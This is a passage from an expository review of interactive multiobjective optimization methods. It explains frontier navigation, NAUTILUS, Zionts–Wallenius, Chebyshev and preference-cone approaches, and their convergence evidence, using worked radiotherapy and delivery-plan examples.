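where yᵢ is the new value of objective i and zᵢ the current one. In other words, it keeps the worst setback on any of the other objectives as small as it can.

Here are three invented plans, with all values in grays, the unit of radiation dose. Lower is better in every column, and we assume that mixing plans averages their values exactly.

| Plan | Unevenness of dose in the tumour | Dose to the spinal cord | Dose to a salivary gland |
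|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 20 | 22 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 18 |

The planner starts from plan A and drags the spinal cord dose down from 30 to 25 gray. The best response is half A and half B, with an unevenness of 4 gray and a gland dose of 21 gray. If the planner had first locked the gland dose at no more than 20 gray, the same drag would have produced half A, a quarter B and a quarter C, with an unevenness of 5 gray. The planner learns that lowering the gland dose by one gray raises unevenness by one gray, without having assigned a weight to either.

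This works only if the stored plans cover the possibilities well. A related system by Thieke and colleagues starts by computing a plan for every combination of objectives, minimizing the worst value within that combination. That makes 2ᵖ − 1 plans for p objectives, or 31 for five. The software then adds more plans to fill the gaps between these, and the whole process runs unattended.

Mixing can't handle the choice of how many beams to fire and from which angles, so Craft and Monz later computed a separate frontier for each arrangement of beams. The planner moves along one frontier with buttons marked up and down, can lock any objective at its current value, and can press another button to switch to a different arrangement that might improve a given objective.

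Allmendinger and colleagues' review contains little evidence on clinical use. They report that Thieke and colleagues used their system in two clinical test cases, and that nobody had tested a second system, by Ehrgott and Winz, in a clinic. Two cases are enough to show that clinicians can use such a tool, but not that it improves treatment or saves time. The review is also more than ten years old, so it is a poor guide to what hospitals do today.

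### Starting from the worst values

Every step along the frontier makes some objective worse. The NAUTILUS methods avoid these losses by starting well away from the frontier. Miettinen and Ruiz (2016) argue in *NAUTILUS Framework* that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains and tend to stay close to where they began, so a search along the frontier may end too early. The user instead starts at the nadir point, which combines the worst value of each objective on the frontier, and every objective improves until the search reaches the frontier.

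The user first says how many steps to take. At each step, they indicate which improvements matter most, and the solver finds a Pareto optimal outcome f in that direction. But the user doesn't go all the way to f. If n steps remain, counting the present one, the next point is

z_new = ((n − 1)/n) · z_old + (1/n) · f

With four steps left, the user moves a quarter of the distance to f, then a third of what remains, then half, then all of it. The points along the way may not correspond to any real plan, but there is always a Pareto optimal outcome at least as good as each of them on every objective.

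To see this at work, take the five delivery plans from (6,000, 38) to (25,000, 34). Their nadir point is (25,000, 38). The user chooses four steps and wants both objectives to improve equally, relative to their ranges. The solver picks (14,000, 35) as f, because it covers 58 percent of the cost range and 75 percent of the time range, and no other plan covers as much on its weaker objective. If the user never changes direction, the search goes like this:

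| Step | Cost and time shown | Lowest cost still reachable | Shortest time still reachable | Plans still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (25,000, 38) | 6,000 | 34 | 5 |
| 1 | (22,250, 37.25) | 8,000 | 35 | 3 |
| 2 | (19,500, 36.5) | 9,000 | 35 | 2 |
| 3 | (16,750, 35.75) | 14,000 | 35 | 1 |
| 4 | (14,000, 35) | 14,000 | 35 | 1 |

A plan is reachable if it is no worse than the current point on either objective. The solver finds the lowest reachable cost by minimizing cost among plans that are no slower than the current point, and the lowest reachable time by minimizing time among plans that cost no more. The user sees these limits along with a measure of progress, here 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent.

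The only numbers on the screen that get worse are the two columns of limits. After the first step, the user has gained 2,750 euros and 45 seconds but can no longer reach the cheapest plan or the fastest one. Someone who realizes at the second step that cost matters more can still turn towards (9,000, 36), but at the third they would have to go back first. So the user gives up options instead of current values. Miettinen and Ruiz openly describe the shrinking ranges as what the user gives up for each step. Experiments are needed to test whether people find this easier than giving up current values.

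NAUTILUS also again requires users to compare the importance of objectives, which earlier methods had avoided. In its original form, the user either ranks the objectives by how important it is to improve them or divides 100 points among them. These points act as weights, so the result depends on the objectives' ranges. For example, a 50:50 split leads to (14,000, 35) with the five plans above, but to (25,000, 34) with all ten plans on the frontier. In a later version, NAUTILUS 2, the user instead states ratios, such as how many minutes of improvement should accompany each 1,000 euros saved. This makes the units explicit, but people don't usually have opinions about ratios of desired improvements.

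Miettinen and Ruiz suggest that the approach could suit negotiations, because every party gains in every round. That may well help keep people negotiating. The parties would still need to watch the limits closely, since an early round could rule out the outcome one of them cares about most.

### Choosing between points, or steering

*E-NAUTILUS* (Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues, 2015) adapted the idea to problems that take a long time to compute. The software prepares a large set of nearly Pareto optimal outcomes in advance. The user decides how many steps to take and how many points to see at each one. At every step, the software sorts the reachable outcomes into that many groups, picks a representative of each, and moves from the current point towards each one by the same formula as before. The user chooses the resulting point they like best. At the end, the software can check the chosen outcome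 against the original problem and improve it if possible, unless that would take too long.

Suppose the representatives at the first of four steps are (9,000, 36) and (25,000, 34). The user would choose between the points (21,000, 37.5) and (25,000, 37). The screen would also show that the shortest time still reachable is 35 minutes from the first point and 34 from the second. Neither point is worse than the starting point, but the first is cheaper and the second is faster, so the user still has to weigh cost against time. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the points represent different tradeoffs. They let the user decide how many to compare, and cite as an advantage that picking a point is simpler than describing an improvement.

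The representatives can also hide the extremes, because a group's most typical member is seldom its cheapest or fastest outcome. The software keeps points that lead to the extremes in an archive, but users have to know to ask for them.

*NAUTILUS Navigator* (Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) combined the slow approach to the frontier with steering in real time. The software divides the journey into 100 steps and takes one to five of them a second, depending on the speed the user sets, so an uninterrupted journey lasts 20 to 100 seconds. The user steers by setting a target and can add upper limits. For each objective, the screen shows a band running from the best to the worst value still reachable, rather than a current outcome. The bands narrow from left to right as the journey continues, and the user can return to an earlier moment by clicking on that part of a band.

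The paper follows one user through the problem of making a power plant's auxiliary equipment more efficient. The objectives were energy saved, money invested and the rate of return on the investment. The software could draw on 2,118 outcomes, with investments from 0.05 to 9.28 million euros.

This user had a budget of 3 million euros but wanted to see what 4 million would buy. He asked for 30,000 megawatt-hours of savings, an investment of 4 million and a return of 60 percent, and started navigating at full speed. After a few seconds, he saw the largest reachable saving falling towards 30,000. He stopped, lowered his targets to an investment of 3 million euros and a return of 45 percent, and let the navigation run to its end. The result was a saving of 30,700 megawatt-hours and a return of 46.1 percent, for an investment of 3.26 million euros.

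That was over budget. He went back to a point from which cheaper outcomes were still reachable, set 3 million euros as a firm limit and kept his targets as they were. This time he accepted the result, which was 26,000 megawatt-hours, 2.54 million euros and a return of 50.3 percent. Ruiz and colleagues present the session as a demonstration, and it can't show that he would have done worse with another method. It does show that being able to go back mattered, because otherwise the search would have left him with a plan he couldn't afford.

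### What each method demands and what it takes away

The controls look alike, but the methods differ in what they keep in view and what they put out of reach.

| Method | What the user supplies | What the screen shows | What goes out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference direction approach | A target, then a choice along the path | All objectives along the whole path | Nothing |
| Pareto Race | Turns, speed, fixed objectives | Current values as bars | Outcomes beyond a fixed level, until the user relaxes it |
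| Pareto Navigator | A target and a speed | Approximate values along the route so far | Nothing |
| Nonconvex Pareto Navigator | Targets, upper limits and a speed | Approximate values along the route so far | Outcomes beyond a limit, until the user lifts it |
| Radiotherapy sliders | One new value at a time, upper limits | Current values and available ranges | Plans beyond a limit, until the user moves it |
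| NAUTILUS | Number of steps; a ranking or points | One point and the best values still reachable | Part of the frontier as the search advances, unless the user steps back |
| E-NAUTILUS | Number of steps and points; a choice at each step | Several points and the best values reachable from each | As in NAUTILUS |
| NAUTILUS Navigator | A target, a speed, upper limits | Narrowing bands of reachable values | As in NAUTILUS |

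When moving along the frontier, the user immediately sees what each gain makes worse and can undo any move by reversing it. With the NAUTILUS methods, it is easy to overlook which outcomes have become unreachable, and a user who wants one back has to notice the loss and retrace their steps. The first few steps are therefore risky for someone who knows little about the problem, because that is when a 50:50 split or a round-number target is most likely to be a guess. Going slowly at first and watching the limits of what is still reachable more closely than the current values would reduce the risk.

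Hartikainen and colleagues propose two tests of whether a user is in control: the user should be able to reach attainable values they have in mind and avoid values they dislike. An approximation can fail the first test if it leaves out the part of the frontier where the wanted outcome lies. Mixtures of stored plans, for instance, can't go beyond what the stored plans span. The nonconvex version of Pareto Navigator uses artificial points partly to solve this problem. They let the user move past the computed outcomes, and the final step then looks for a real outcome nearby.

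Newer systems also let users steer by something other than the objectives. Nieminen describes one for chemical engineers, published by Baldan and colleagues in 2023, that gives every design variable its own slider. An engineer can drag a design variable to see how the objectives change, or drag an objective to see how the design would have to change. For plans that involve a few yes-or-no choices, a system by Collicott and colleagues shows how close each alternative would come to the current outcome, so the user can tell whether a different choice would work just as well.

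Navigation gets harder as the number of objectives grows. Allmendinger and colleagues reported that applications had used at most about five. For larger problems, they suggest grouping the objectives or navigating through a few at a time, because the user would otherwise have to follow too many moving values at once.

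## What a user's choices reveal, and when the search provably converges

An interactive session produces a chosen plan, and it can also produce an estimate of the user's tradeoffs, which an assistant could use to suggest a better first plan next time. The plan succeeds if the user is content with it, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumptions that link the user's answers to their preferences.

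Miettinen and colleagues distinguish psychological convergence, where the person is convinced they have found a satisfactory outcome, from mathematical convergence, where the search is proven to reach the maximum of a value function. They argue that designers should care more about the psychological kind. Most of the proofs are for methods that infer something about the value function from the user's answers.

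### From a plan to a price

Suppose a user of the delivery assistant keeps the plan (14,000, 35) and turns down (9,000, 36) and (25,000, 34). Assume that value is linear, so a minute is worth the same p euros everywhere on the frontier. The best plan then has the lowest cost + p × time. Keeping (14,000, 35) over (9,000, 36) means that 14,000 + 35p is less than 9,000 + 36p, so p is above 5,000. Turning down (25,000, 34) means that p is below 11,000.

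Any price in that range makes (14,000, 35) the best plan on the frontier, so an assistant that only needs to find the plan can stop here. To narrow the range, the assistant should ask which of the two rejected plans the user prefers. The faster one costs 16,000 euros more and saves two minutes, so the answer depends on whether a minute is worth more or less than 8,000 euros. That is halfway between 5,000 and 11,000, and no other pair of plans splits the range as evenly. Comparing (14,000, 35) with another plan on the frontier would not narrow the range.

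A smooth frontier, with no corners or gaps, gives a more exact result, because the user's marginal rate of substitution equals the tradeoff rate at the best outcome. If the user would pay more for a minute than it costs at some point on the frontier, they should keep moving, and if they would pay less, they should turn back. *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm* (Kaliszewski and Zionts, 2004) proves a matching result for weighted sums in convex problems. The ratio of the weights equals the tradeoff rate where the frontier is smooth and only bounds it at a corner. The plan (14,000, 35) is like a corner, with a rate of 5,000 on one side and 11,000 on the other.

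If value isn't linear, the inferred range can be badly wrong. Suppose a manager who has promised an average of 35 minutes values avoiding each minute above 35 at 15,000 euros, and saving each minute below it at 100. This manager also keeps (14,000, 35) and turns down the other two plans, yet neither price is between 5,000 and 11,000. The extra question doesn't reveal the error, because the manager prefers (9,000, 36) to (25,000, 34) and the assistant narrows its range to between 5,000 and 8,000.

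### Zionts–Wallenius: cutting down the weights

*An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem* (Zionts and Wallenius, 1976) turns this kind of inference into a search. The software starts with arbitrary positive weights, finds the outcome with the best weighted sum, and asks the user to compare it with each neighbouring corner of the frontier. When less is better, a preference for outcome a over outcome b means that the weights λ must satisfy

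Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ < Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ

Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the software picks its next weights from those that remain. If two outcomes are too similar to compare, it asks about a tradeoff instead, such as whether the user would like to pay 5,000 euros for each minute saved. The search ends when the user prefers none of the neighbours to the current outcome.

Suppose the software starts at (9,000, 36) and the user values a minute at 7,000 euros. The neighbouring corners are (6,000, 38) and (14,000, 35). The 37-minute plan is not a corner because no weights can select it. The user prefers (14,000, 35), which shows that they value a minute at more than 5,000 euros. New weights that fit this answer might lead to (14,000, 35), and one more comparison, with (25,000, 34), would then end the search.

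The 1976 proof of convergence assumes that the user's value function is linear or, more generally, concave. *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method* (Zionts and Wallenius, 1983) extends the method to pseudoconcave functions, for which a move that brings no gain at first never leads to a better outcome later. In an earlier survey, Miettinen explains that when the objectives and constraints are linear, a corner is guaranteed to be the best outcome overall if the user likes none of the frontier's edges that lead away from it. If the user has rejected only the neighbouring corners, a better outcome may still lie on a face between them, where the method can't find it because it searches only corners.

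The effect of a wrong answer depends on whether it contradicts the others. Suppose the user mistakenly says they prefer (6,000, 38) to (9,000, 36), which puts the price below 1,500. No weights satisfy both this answer and the earlier one, so the software deletes the oldest inequalities until some weights fit again. This removes the mistake if it came first, but otherwise it removes a correct answer, and the software has to ask more questions to recover.

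A wrong answer is more dangerous when it is consistent with the user's other answers. If the user mistakenly picks (25,000, 34) over (14,000, 35), the price they put on a minute appears to be above 11,000 euros, which is compatible with its being above 5,000. The user then turns down (100,000, 30). Unless the software repeats the earlier question, the search ends with the user paying 11,000 euros for a minute that is worth 7,000 to them.

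Answers can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake. A manager whose favourite plan is (8,000, 37) prefers it to both (6,000, 38) and (9,000, 36), and no single price per minute fits both answers. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming* attributes such conflicts to approximating a nonlinear value function with linear weights. Dropping inequalities then discards correct information. There is still a case for dropping the oldest ones, because people learn during a search and their later answers may be better informed.

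### Geoffrion–Dyer–Feinberg: asking for the rate itself

*An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization* (Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg, 1972) has the user state marginal rates of substitution directly. The software uses these rates to find a direction that increases the value function, and the user decides how far to move in that direction.

The method needs outcomes that vary continuously, so suppose the company can use one plan on some days and another on the rest, and cares about the averages. At (9,000, 36), the user says a minute is worth 7,000 euros. The software looks for the best plan at that price, which is (14,000, 35), and shows some outcomes on the way there, such as (10,250, 35.75), (11,500, 35.5) and (12,750, 35.25). Further minutes may be worth less to this user as deliveries get faster, so suppose they stop at (11,500, 35.5), which means using each plan half the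 time. There they say a minute is worth 5,000 euros, which is also what it costs along this line, so no further move would help.

This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to maximize a function through a series of linear approximations, except that the user supplies the slopes. It converges if the value function is smooth and concave, the objectives are smooth, the attainable set is convex and bounded and includes its boundary, and the user's answers become increasingly exact. Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg claimed that each of the early rounds at least halves the remaining error, but they could not say how many of these rounds there would be. Progress then slows as the search zigzags towards the optimum. If the value function is linear, the search reaches the optimum in one round.

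Miettinen reports a result by Dyer that, under certain assumptions, moderately inconsistent answers only slow the search down. In the delivery example, the effect of an error depends on its direction. If the user gives a rate of 12,000 euros per minute instead of 7,000, the software moves toward (25,000, 34). Each minute saved along that line costs 8,000 euros, so the user refuses every step and can give a new rate. The outcomes on offer may also be wasteful, because the halfway point is (17,000, 35) and an existing plan takes the same time for 14,000 euros. If the user gives a rate of 4,000 euros, the software finds nothing better than the current plan and stops at once, leaving the user at (9,000, 36) although the half-and-half mixture would have suited them better.

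People also find the question hard. Miettinen repeats the example of asking a politician what rise in unemployment would exactly offset a one percent fall in inflation. The interactive surrogate worth trade-off method avoids the question by having the software propose a trade at the frontier's rate. The user scores how desirable the trade is, for instance from 10 to −10. When every trade scores zero, the search can stop.

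Exact rates contain more information than simple choices. In a simulation study, *Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support* found that searching for points of indifference had a great advantage over relying on preferences alone.

### The Chebyshev method: closing in on a favourite

The Chebyshev method, which Steuer and Choo published in 1983, asks only which of several outcomes the user likes best. The software minimizes the largest weighted distance from a point slightly better than the ideal, and varies the weights to get different outcomes. With distances scaled by the ranges of all 14 delivery plans, the weights lead to these results:

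| Weight on time (the rest is on cost) | Plan returned |
|---|---|
| Above 0.83 | (100,000, 30) |
| 0.45 to 0.83 | (25,000, 34) |
| 0.24 to 0.45 | (14,000, 35) |
| 0.11 to 0.24 | (9,000, 36) |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | (8,000, 37) |
| 0.02 to 0.07 | (6,000, 38) |
| Below 0.02 | A plan of 39 minutes or more |

Suppose the software tries the weights 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give the four fastest plans on the frontier. (The full method solves for twice as many weights as it needs and shows the results that differ most from one another.) The user picks (14,000, 35). The software then centres a narrower interval on 0.27, the weight that points most directly at this plan. If it halves the width every time, the next interval runs from 0.02 to 0.52, and the sample now includes (8,000, 37). Once the user has picked the same plan four times, every weight left in the interval returns it.

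The method needs only mild assumptions, namely that the objectives are bounded and that the user prefers more of each objective to less. Every Pareto optimal outcome has weights that lead to it, so the method can converge to any of them. But the interval shrinks whatever the user chooses, so the method would converge on some plan even if they clicked at random. The result is best for the user only if they choose well and the interval doesn't shrink too fast. Miettinen notes that the speed of convergence is very hard to establish.

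One mistaken choice can exclude the plan the user wants. If the user picks (100,000, 30) by mistake in the first round, the next interval of weights runs from 0.5 to 1, which leaves only the two most expensive plans on the frontier. Later rounds can't restore the discarded weights. *Modified interactive Chebyshev algorithm (MICA) for convex multiobjective programming* (Luque, Ruiz and Steuer, 2010) replaces the interval with aspiration and reservation levels, which the user can move again in any round.

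We can also infer little from the final weights about how much of one objective a user would trade for another, because a weight of 0.27 on time selects (14,000, 35) only with this formula and this scaling.

### Preference cones: ruling out plans without a price

*Solving the Discrete Multiple Criteria Problem using Convex Cones* (Korhonen, Wallenius and Zionts, 1984) draws conclusions from choices without assuming linear value. It needs only a value function f that rises when any objective improves and is quasi-concave, which means that a mixture of two outcomes is never worse than the worse of the two:

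f(tX + (1 − t)Y) ≥ min{f(X), f(Y)} for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1

Suppose the user prefers a to b. Draw a line from a through b and continue to some point z on the other side. Since b lies between a and z, it is a mixture of them. If z were better than b, both ingredients would be better than their mixture, which quasi-concavity forbids. So z is no better than b, and neither is anything that is worse than z on every objective. If the user prefers several outcomes aᵢ to b, the same argument covers every point

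z = b + Σᵢ μᵢ(b − aᵢ), with μᵢ ≥ 0

These points form the preference cone.

In the delivery example, the line from (14,000, 35) through (25,000, 34) reaches (69,000, 30). The actual 30-minute plan costs 100,000 euros, so it can't be better than (25,000, 34), and the software never has to ask about it. In the other direction, the line through (9,000, 36) reaches (4,000, 37), which is cheaper than any plan on the list, and continues to even lower costs, so all the slower plans are ruled out too. The user's two answers therefore eliminate the seven remaining plans on the frontier and prove that (14,000, 35) is the best. The proof also holds for the manager who promised 35 minutes, even though the linear estimate of that manager's prices was wrong.

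For a finite list, the original method continues until one alternative is left. *Using convex preference cones in multiple criteria decision making and related fields* (Nasrabadi, Dehnokhalaji and colleagues, 2019) reports that a later heuristic needed about 20 comparisons in tests with 100 to 150 alternatives and four objectives. The paper also describes an exact algorithm for integer problems, in which the choices are whole numbers. This algorithm is guaranteed to find the most preferred outcome but takes a lot of computation when the problem is large.

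A wrong answer can eliminate much of the list. If the user mistakenly chooses (25,000, 34) over (14,000, 35), the cone rules out every slower plan as well, and only the two most expensive plans on the frontier remain.

Software can check whether any quasi-concave value function fits a user's answers. Suppose a user prefers both (9,000, 36) and (25,000, 34) to (14,000, 35). The check would reject these answers. Under a quasi-concave function, the midpoint of the first two plans, (17,000, 35), can't be worse than both, and (14,000, 35) is cheaper than the midpoint for the same time. Yet a manager who earns a bonus for reaching 34 minutes, and otherwise cares only about cost, could sincerely answer this way. Nasrabadi and colleagues point out that passing the check doesn't prove the user's value function is quasi-concave.

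### Keeping a probability for each price

A Bayesian method treats each answer as evidence that may be mistaken. It assigns a probability to every candidate value function and updates it after each answer:

P(candidate | answer) ∝ P(answer | candidate) × P(candidate)

As a simple example, suppose a minute is worth 3,000, 6,500, 9,500 or 15,000 euros, each equally likely at first, and that the user answers wrongly one time in ten. The user keeps (14,000, 35) over both neighbours, then chooses (9,000, 36) over (25,000, 34). Later they contradict themselves by choosing (25,000, 34) over (14,000, 35).

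| Value of a minute | At the start | After keeping (14,000, 35) | After preferring (9,000, 36) to (25,000, 34) | After the contradictory answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 euros | 25% | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| 6,500 euros | 25% | 45% | 81% | 75% |
| 9,500 euros | 25% | 45% | 9% | 8% |
| 15,000 euros | 25% | 5% | 1% | 8% |

With strict inequalities, the contradictory answer would have ruled out every price. Here it lowers the probability of 6,500 euros from 81 to 75 percent. The average price is now about 7,170 euros, so the plan (14,000, 35) still has the best expected value.

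Over many questions, the probability of the true price approaches one, provided that it is among the candidates, that the questions can distinguish it from the others, and that mistakes are independent and happen at the assumed rate. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, because a user who thinks the costs cover a week when they cover a day will make the same mistake every time, and further questions will only raise the probability of a wrong price.

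Real systems use richer sets of candidates. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to convert free-form feedback into a form that a Bayesian search can use. According to Ceyhan, the search relies on a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so value doesn't have to be linear.

### Why steering is weaker evidence

All these inferences work back from a user's answer to the preferences that would have produced it, so they need a rule for how preferences produce answers. For pairwise choices, the obvious rule is that people pick the outcome they value more. Stated rates of substitution also follow from a value function. Targets do not follow from one, which is why Miettinen and colleagues call the reference point method ad hoc. They also call classification and navigation methods ad hoc.

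A target of (8,000, 33) could come from someone who values a minute at 3,000 euros or at 10,000. It could be a wish, an opening bid or an experiment. Software that treated the power plant user's target of 4 million euros as a preference would have modeled him as willing to go a million over budget.

Movement along the frontier is ambiguous for similar reasons. A user may pass through an outcome to see what comes next, turn around out of curiosity, or stop because they are tired. In a NAUTILUS method, the points along the way may not be attainable. The outcome the user accepts is better evidence, but it shows a preference only over the alternatives they noticed and remembered. To learn the rate at which a user would trade one objective for another, an assistant could let them steer freely and then ask them to compare the accepted outcome with its neighbours on either side.

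Hard limits make even direct comparisons harder to interpret. If the user turned down (25,000, 34) because the budget was 20,000 euros, the choice doesn't show that a minute is worth less than 11,000 euros to them. They might buy that minute with a larger budget.

### Using the estimate for a new task

To reuse what it has learned, an assistant should store how much of one objective the user would give up for a given gain in another, rather than storing weights. As with "equal weights", the tradeoff that rescaled weights imply can change when the next day's list has different plans, even if the user's preferences haven't changed.

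The price also depends on the number of orders, because the user was paying to take a minute off the average for all the current orders. If there were 20,000 orders, the range of 5,000 to 11,000 euros is 25 to 55 cents per order. If the user cares equally about each order, the range for a day with 10,000 orders would be 2,500 to 5,500 euros.

Even when the objectives and circumstances stay the same, how far an old answer reaches depends on the assumption about value. In work that Nasrabadi and colleagues review, Korhonen and colleagues sorted new alternatives into those that are surely better than the current favourite, surely worse, or possibly better. Here is that test for some new plans, with (14,000, 35) as the favourite and the two original comparisons as the only evidence:

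| New plan | If value is linear | If value is only quasi-concave |
|---|---|---|
| (13,000, 35) | Better | Better |
| (17,000, 34) | Better | Possibly better |
| (20,000, 34) | Possibly better | Possibly better |
| (50,000, 32) | Worse | Worse |

The plan (17,000, 34) costs 3,000 euros more for a one-minute improvement. An assistant that assumes linear value would switch to it without asking, because the user seems willing to pay more than 5,000 euros per minute. The manager who promised 35 minutes would then pay 3,000 euros for a minute worth 100. When a new plan is "possibly better" under the weaker assumption, the assistant should ask.

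Estimates are safest to reuse for small changes near outcomes the user has already compared. They are much less reliable for large changes, or when another objective has changed. The same manager might pay far more to save a minute on a night when many orders are already late. Even then, an old estimate can suggest which plan to show first.

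## Evidence that people end at an outcome they want

*Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) reviewed 48 experiments on interactive methods. In 27 of them, the search ended when the decision maker was satisfied. A satisfied person may not have reached the outcome that suits them best, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

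### What should count as convergence

Miettinen and colleagues begin their case for psychological convergence by describing search as a constructive process, in which people form a conviction about what is possible and weigh it against their changing preferences. If preferences change during the search, there is no fixed value function to maximize, so a proof about maximizing one doesn't apply to the user's situation.

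But people can be convinced and still be wrong. Suppose a user of the delivery assistant sees (5,000, 49), insists on 30 minutes, learns that this costs 100,000 euros, and goes back to the cheapest plan for good. This user is sure that speed is unaffordable, although another 50 cents would have cut the time to 39 minutes. Stopping doesn't prove that someone is convinced, since people also stop because they are tired. When the software's own rule ends the search, Miettinen and colleagues require a check that the person agrees to stop. They don't require one when the person ends it, but a tired user needs that check just as much.

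*Psychological Stability of Solutions in the Multiple Criteria Decision Problems* (Kaliszewski and Michalowski, 1997) proposed a stricter test, which calls a solution psychologically stable if its values are satisfactory and its global tradeoffs are acceptable. A global tradeoff is the most that one objective could gain per unit lost on another, among all outcomes that make no other objective worse. At (5,000, 49), the user could gain 22.5 minutes per euro by moving to (5,000.4, 40), and hardly anyone would knowingly turn that down. At (9,000, 36), the best available trades are saving 1,500 euros per extra minute or spending 5,000 euros per minute saved, so a user who wants neither has a good reason to stay.

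Kaliszewski and Michalowski argue that once several outcomes all have satisfactory values, those values no longer help a person choose among them, so the person should consider the tradeoffs instead. Their test would have helped the user at 49 minutes. It takes more effort because the user has to judge rates of exchange, though turning down an actual offer is easier than naming a rate from scratch.

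A more practical reason not to rely on proofs is that real searches are short. Afsar and colleagues cite a finding that real applications take surprisingly few rounds. Among the demonstrations they list with a human decision maker, the searches with a reported number of rounds took between three and seven. A guarantee about the fiftieth round doesn't help someone who stops after the fifth, and a method without any proof may still work well for that person. A proof is therefore neither clearly necessary nor clearly sufficient for a method to work in practice. People need to learn enough about the attainable outcomes within a very few rounds to choose with confidence.

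This standard sets a high bar for speed but does little to measure accuracy. Someone who is confident after three rounds may have used a good method, or may not have noticed better options. People may also stop searching early because they dislike losses, which makes trading off on the frontier stressful, as Afsar and colleagues note. The NAUTILUS methods try to avoid this reaction. In experiments with the reference direction approach, people settled on a solution unexpectedly fast, yet their choices were persistently intransitive. For example, someone might prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. A person with those preferences has no favourite among the three, so finishing quickly can't mean that they have found one.

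### Stopping when nothing is noticeably better

Wierzbicki (2000), in *Parallel approaches to parametric optimization and the convergence of interactive decision support*, kept the convergence proof but no longer required the search to reach an exact maximum. He argued that people usually care only about significant improvements, so a search can stop once no attainable outcome would be noticeably better.

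His procedure, Outranking Trials, has two stages. In the first, people explore freely with reference points or some other method. Once their preferences have settled, they ask the software to look for something they would like better than their current outcome. For this, they state four thresholds on each objective:

- the smallest gain that matters to them
- the smallest loss that matters to them
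- a larger gain that makes an outcome a serious rival
- a loss so large that it rules an outcome out

The software first looks for a rival that brings the larger gain on at least one objective and no noticeable loss on any. If it finds none, it accepts a rival whose noticeable gains outnumber its noticeable losses by at least k objectives, provided no loss is large enough to rule it out. It starts with k just below the number of objectives and loosens the test by lowering k step by step to 1.

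The solver can run each test with an ordinary reference point. Suppose a user at (5,000, 49) wouldn't notice a loss below 500 euros but considers saving a whole minute a serious gain. The solver then sets the target (5,500, 48) and checks whether any plan meets it. The plan (5,000.5, 39) does, so the user sees a better plan after all. With p objectives, one round can take up to 2ᵖ checks, or 128 for seven objectives. Computers can run these in parallel, and the user only has to judge any competing plans they find.

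The proof assumes that the user has a continuous value function that no longer changes, and that the set of attainable outcomes is bounded and includes its boundary. It also assumes that an outcome passes one of the tests exactly when it is better than the current one by at least a fixed amount Δv. Every rival the user accepts raises the value by at least Δv. The value can't keep rising by that much forever, so the trials end after finitely many steps, at an outcome within Δv of the best. Wierzbicki could not say in advance how many steps that would take, and he reported only preliminary tests.

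The assumption about Δv is strong, and it does not hold in the delivery example. Suppose the user ignores losses below 500 euros or half a minute, and counts 2,000 euros or one minute as a serious gain. Then no rival beats (100,000, 30), because every cheaper plan on the frontier is at least four minutes slower, a noticeable loss. Seven of the ten plans on the frontier pass all the tests, whatever the user thinks a minute is worth. For a user who values a minute at 7,000 euros, (14,000, 35) is better than (100,000, 30) by the equivalent of 51,000 euros, but the trials would never lead them to it.

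With more objectives, gains on several can outvote a loss on another, so the software will find more rivals. The vote doesn't account for the size of gains and losses, as long as they are noticeable and no loss reaches the limit. This can produce bad suggestions, but each takes only a moment of the user's time. So the trials are good at catching improvements that require almost no sacrifice, but they can't show how much a user with only two objectives should pay to save a minute.

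### Testing methods on programmed preferences

In a simulation, the researcher knows what the user wants because the researcher writes the preferences. A program answers the method's questions according to a value function, sometimes with deliberate errors, and the researcher compares the final outcome with the true best one. For example, if the programmed user values a minute at 7,000 euros, the best plan is (14,000, 35). A search that ends at (9,000, 36) is worse by the equivalent of 2,000 euros, and one that ends at (25,000, 34) is worse by 4,000 euros.

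*Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support* applied this approach to choices from a list, varying the assumptions built into the methods. It mainly concluded that methods have to allow for nonlinear value, which it represented by joining straight segments with different slopes. Methods that did this and also used questions about pairwise tradeoffs were highly robust to errors of judgment. Simulations have supported both goal programming methods and methods based on value functions, but they have also shown that either kind can give very poor results if implemented carelessly.

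In the Monte Carlo study, fitting a similar value function before the search, without any interaction, led to solutions of very similar quality to those found interactively. This is limited evidence against interactive methods, because the programmed preferences were complete from the start. A real user might give much worse answers before seeing any plans than after seeing a few, and a simulation with fixed preferences leaves that difference out.

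Simulations also provide little evidence about how many rounds people need. In seven of the 15 experiments with value functions that Afsar and colleagues list, the researchers set the number of rounds in advance, from one to 15. Only four experiments ended when the value had almost stopped improving, and the other 11 ended by a technical rule, such as a limit on computation. Afsar and colleagues find it hard to believe that a real decision maker would be happy for a method to stop just because it had reached a preset number of rounds.

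Value functions also can't replace people in reference point methods, because they don't determine which target a user would name. Researchers have therefore written programs, called artificial decision makers, that produce the targets too. According to *Comparing reference point based interactive multiobjective optimization methods*, researchers use these programs because extensive tests with people may be too expensive.

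Afsar and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the program produces each new target by combining core preferences, which never change, with a current context, which changes during the search. In the other, the researcher picks the favourite outcomes beforehand, and the program generates preferences within a cone around them. The cone narrows each round to imitate learning.

Such programs never get tired, and researchers can repeat a test exactly. But the results depend on an invented rule for choosing targets, and a method may do well because that rule suits it. The choice of units could also decide which method wins, because tests of the first design measure the distance from the steady preferences to the final outcome. If those preferences are (8,000, 33), the nearest delivery plan is (8,000, 37) when distance is measured in raw euros and minutes, but (14,000, 35) when each objective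 is first divided by its range over all 14 plans.

Afsar and colleagues say that only tests with people can show whether a method leaves its users convinced, spares them effort and makes them feel in control. The same limit applies when a language model plays the user, as in some tests of chat assistants.

### Experiments with people

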